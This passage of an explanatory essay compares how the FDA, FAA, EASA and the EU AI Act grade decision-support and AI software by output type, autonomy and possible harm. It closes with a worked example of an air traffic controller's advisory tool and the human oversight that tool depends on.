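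The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists suitable allergy medicines and one that ranks chemotherapy drugs. Both are exempt if they meet the four criteria, but the IMDRF grid would put them in different categories. The allergy program would be in category I. The chemotherapy program would be in category III if cancer counts as a critical condition and the ranking drives treatment, or category II if the ranking only informs treatment. The distinction between driving and informing is open to argument, much like the FDA's distinction between recommending and directing.

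Seriousness matters in some parts of US law. Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device cannot use the exemption, and the government can remove the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA also sorts devices into three risk classes. But for most decision-support software, seriousness does not determine whether it is a device.

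The IMDRF grid has no legal force in the United States. The FDA's 2026 guidance refers readers to it for more about risk but does not use it to decide which software is exempt. A 2019 draft of the guidance included a risk-based framework, but the final 2022 version left it out, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance reissued on 29 January still refers to that document and links to the IMDRF's copy.

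The FDA may be moving back towards a grid for generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper that combines the consequences of relying on a wrong output with four levels of activity: non-directive, action-directing, acting under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper treats a risk score differently from a strongly worded recommendation to act. The 2022 guidance had put both in the same group.

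In the earlier formula, the consequences correspond to the harm, c. The activity level roughly indicates d, the chance of catching an error, because people have less opportunity to intervene as software becomes more autonomous. Neither this grid nor the IMDRF's includes p, the chance that the software is wrong, so regulators still need test results to estimate the expected harm.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not yet policy, and the agency states that it is for discussion only. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing views. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which functions are devices or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.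 Language models make both questions harder to answer because they mix information with recommendations.

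## Aviation and EU rules: grading an output by its possible harm

For most medical decision-support software, the FDA looks at the form of the output and the urgency of the decision. Aircraft certification instead starts from the damage a failure could do. An aircraft maker works out how each system can fail, grades each failure by its effects, and has to show that the worst ones are extremely rare. The FAA first attached probabilities to this scheme in 1982, because aircraft were gaining more safety-critical systems and it did not want these to make catastrophic accidents more likely.

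The current grades for large aircraft are in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular, which is guidance on complying with a rule:

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
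| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 90,000 hours, or 90 million hours in all. A major failure that occurred as often as its limit allows would happen about 900 times, a hazardous one nine times and a catastrophic one 0.09 times, so the fleet would probably never experience the catastrophic failure. But the limit applies to each failure separately, so 100 different catastrophic failures at the limit would add up to about nine accidents. The FAA treats the numbers as a guide for engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems.

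In the earlier formula, the grades correspond to the harm, c, and the limits apply to the chance of error, p. Each step up the scale makes the limit 100 times stricter. The chance of catching an error, d, has no limit of its own, but it affects the grade because a failure that the crew notice and can handle does less harm than a wrong output they believe.

### A blank display and a wrong one

Makers therefore have to assess the loss of an output separately from a wrong output that looks right, which the FAA calls misleading. FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), on electronic displays, gives example grades from aircraft that regulators had already certified:

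| Information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Airspeed, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic, if the stall or overspeed warning is also lost |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |
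| Crew alerts | Major | Major, but worse in some cases |

Attitude means whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level, which a pilot in cloud cannot judge by feel. If both primary displays go blank, the crew can turn to a standby instrument, but if both show the same wrong attitude, the crew have little reason to check the standby. The allowed probability of both displays showing the same wrong attitude is between 100 and 10,000 times lower than that of both going blank.

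The standby also helps the crew settle disagreements between the two primary displays. A misleading attitude on only one primary display is hazardous rather than catastrophic, because the other primary display and the standby still agree. Without the standby, the same failure is catastrophic, because the crew may not be able to tell which primary display is right.

A wrong engine reading can cause an accident by itself. If the display overstates the engines' power during take-off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle just beyond it. If the reading were missing instead, the crew would at least notice.

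A misleading output isn't always graded worse than a lost one, as the vertical-speed row shows. The grade depends on what the crew use the information for and what else they can see. The widest range in the FAA's examples, from major to catastrophic, is for misleading crew procedures, such as an electronic checklist with a wrong step. Of the examples, these are the closest to a recommended action, and their grade depends on the procedure.

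Designers can make a wrong display safer by blanking it. The FAA recommends that the aircraft monitor its main flight information and, when it detects an error, remove the reading or put an X through it. This monitoring should not depend on the processor that produced the error. Similarly, a hospital laboratory can withhold a potassium result of 6.8 and report that the sample was damaged.

### An alert that fails silently

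A broken alert does no harm until the danger it should warn of arrives, so the FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010) advises makers to assess the failure of an alert together with the condition that should have triggered it. The key factor is how long the alert could be broken before anyone finds out.

Suppose an engine-fire alert fails silently once in 10,000 hours, on average, and engine fires occur once in a million hours. (Both figures are invented.) If mechanics test the alert every 200 hours, the chance that it is already broken when a fire starts is about

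200 / (2 × 10,000) = 1%.

A fire without an alert would then occur about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If the aircraft tested the alert before every five-hour flight, the rate would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a quarter of the limit, although the alert would be no more reliable. FirstEnergy's control room had no such test in 2003.

### Alerts sorted by urgency

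Cockpit alerts also have categories of their own, in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which has been in force since January 2011:

| Category | When the crew must know | When they must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

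Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound, while an advisory usually needs only one.

These categories measure time, not harm, so they don't replace the failure grades. They also give "advisory" another meaning. By these definitions, a TCAS resolution advisory would be a warning, because the crew must respond at once.

The assessment also covers false alerts. The FAA warns that frequent false alerts add to the crew's work and may lead them to ignore a real one, as can happen with hospital alerts. It permits designers to block an alert when distracting the crew or prompting them to respond would be dangerous, but it asks for evidence that the blocking does not harm safety. TCAS's height limit, which blocked climb and descend instructions before the Washington collision, involves the same balance between the danger of giving an alert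 and the danger of blocking it.

### Why the numbers fit learned software badly

Nobody can establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show 10⁻⁹, it would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

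For physical parts, engineers can often calculate the rate from known failure rates of components. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults usually come from design mistakes. Regulators therefore ask for more careful development and checking when a failure would be worse. Aircraft software has assurance levels based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor.

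Learned software raises another difficulty, because engineers don't write out the rules it follows. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, note that traditional safety methods were developed for parts that break. They argue that an AI component's effect on safety depends on how it interacts with people, procedures and other systems. The word "failure" is also hard to apply to such software. The FAA defines a failure as something no longer working as intended, but a model with a stated accuracy of 99% is arguably working as intended when it gets one answer in a hundred wrong.

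In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only in parts of a system below assurance levels A and B, or below the two highest software levels in air traffic management. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only in parts at the level for minor failures in aircraft, or at the lowest software level in air traffic management. EASA expects to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

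### EASA's levels of AI

EASA separately sorts AI by its relationship with the user. The sub-levels below come from Issue 2, and Level 0 comes from a table EASA presented in 2026. The examples illustrate the definitions, but a real product's level depends on how people use it.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting old incident reports by topic |
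| 1A | Augments what a person can perceive or understand | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Suggesting the next radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2A | Cooperates, with a set division of tasks | Taxiing along a route while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Collaborates, and can adjust the division of tasks | A virtual co-pilot that takes over radio work when the pilot is busy |
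| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | A drone that a distant operator can stop |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The same drone with nobody watching |

The boundaries between the lower levels depend mostly on output type. The step from 1A to 1B resembles the step from information analysis to decision selection in the four-stage model. The boundaries between the upper levels depend on how much authority the software has. At Level 1, the person makes the decision and carries out the action. At Level 2, the software can select and carry out actions, but the person can override it at any time. At Level 3, the software has full authority.

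So the scale measures both things, one after the other, and it is coarse where decision support requires the most detail. A suggested radio frequency and a new plan for 50 flights would both be at 1B if a person had to approve them, even though a pilot can check the frequency in a second and nobody can fully check the plan. The level also does not depend on how long the user has to decide, which the FDA does consider.

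EASA's level doesn't measure harm either. A Level 2 system that taxis an aircraft slowly could do less damage than a Level 1 system that misinforms a pilot during take-off. The level and the assurance level both affect which of EASA's objectives apply.

EASA is still revising the scheme. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 3 for a ten-week consultation. The proposal covers Level 3 and adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

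### What the EU AI Act does with output

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs. As quoted by Stroeve and colleagues, the definition covers software that infers how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The definition does not rank these four types, and a system that makes predictions can be subject to the same requirements as one that makes decisions.

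How strictly the EU rules treat an AI system depends mainly on how it is used. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes sorting emergency calls.

Output comes back in through Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

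- a narrow procedural task, such as putting documents in order
- improving something that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review
- preparing for an assessment that a person will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

"Preparing for an assessment" is the doubtful category, because a summary can determine the outcome before the person begins, as the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship nearly did. (The Act does not cover military systems, so this is only an analogy.) Makers would also find it hard to judge in advance what counts as "materially influencing" a decision, since the same flag in the crisis-line experiment swayed clinicians with one model and not detectably with the other. The Act originally gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical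 examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. Examples of summaries and flags would be the most useful, since makers at first decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight. Makers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. The article rightly includes information. But awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

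The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aviation follows a separate route, because the Act tells EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. In 2025, EASA published its first proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA has not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual parts of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those affected.

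### One tool for air traffic controllers

Stroeve and colleagues say that AI in cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still at the research stage, and their test case is software that helps controllers put aircraft in order. A tool that suggests how to keep aircraft apart would be a harder test of the rules. Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet will pass too close in six minutes, and the tool suggests sending one down to 33,000 feet. The tool has no record that the controller has just cleared a third aircraft, by radio, to climb to 33,000 feet.

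The maker could sell this tool in several versions:

| Version | Likely EASA level | What the controller must do to stop an error | Worst result if the error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights aircraft that may conflict | 1A | Notice a conflict that the tool missed | Collision |
| Suggests an instruction | 1B | Remember the third aircraft before speaking | Collision |
| Sends the instruction unless the controller cancels it | 2A | Remember the third aircraft before the time runs out | Collision |

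EASA's levels capture the growing authority of the software, and they are right to distinguish the second version from the third. But the worst result is the same in every row, and that is what an aircraft-style assessment would grade first. (The FAA's grades are for aircraft, and European air traffic management has its own assurance levels, so the comparison is approximate.)

If the tool goes blank, the controller goes back to working without it. This might be minor on a quiet night. It could be major if managers had given each controller more aircraft because the tool was there. A misleading suggestion is worse, and how much worse depends on how often controllers catch it. Suppose the tool makes 20 suggestions an hour, one in 10,000 is dangerous, controllers catch 99% of those, and one in 1,000 of the rest ends in a collision despite other safeguards. With ten aircraft under control at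 a time, the rate of collisions per flight hour is

20 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻³ / 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁹.

That is just about acceptable for a catastrophic failure, since the FAA allows some leeway around 10⁻⁹. If controllers catch only 90%, the rate is ten times higher and clearly unacceptable. The software is identical in both cases. (All these inputs are invented.)

Labelling a tool "advisory" would understate the possible harm if its maker assumed that people would catch its mistakes. The maker could argue that the tool only advises and the controller remains responsible, so a wrong suggestion is only a minor or major failure. A lower grade would allow a lower assurance level, with less demanding development and checking. It might also bring the tool below EASA's cap on learned software. Assuming that people would catch the tool's mistakes could therefore lead to more of them.

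The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks probably does not apply to this tool, because it covers only systems on the Act's list of uses and the tool falls under aviation law. EASA's coming rules will therefore matter more. If the exemption did apply, it would raise the same problem, since a suggested instruction is preparation for a controller's decision.

The better remedy is already in the FAA's guidance for displays, which says that laboratory, simulator or flight tests may be needed to confirm a failure's grade, and that a crew expected to cope with a failure must have the information to detect it. For the controllers' tool, the maker's 99% is only a guess until testers plant wrong suggestions in a simulator, with as many aircraft as controllers would handle in service, and count how many the controllers catch. The errors would have to be rare enough that the controllers did not start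 looking for them, so the test would be long and expensive.
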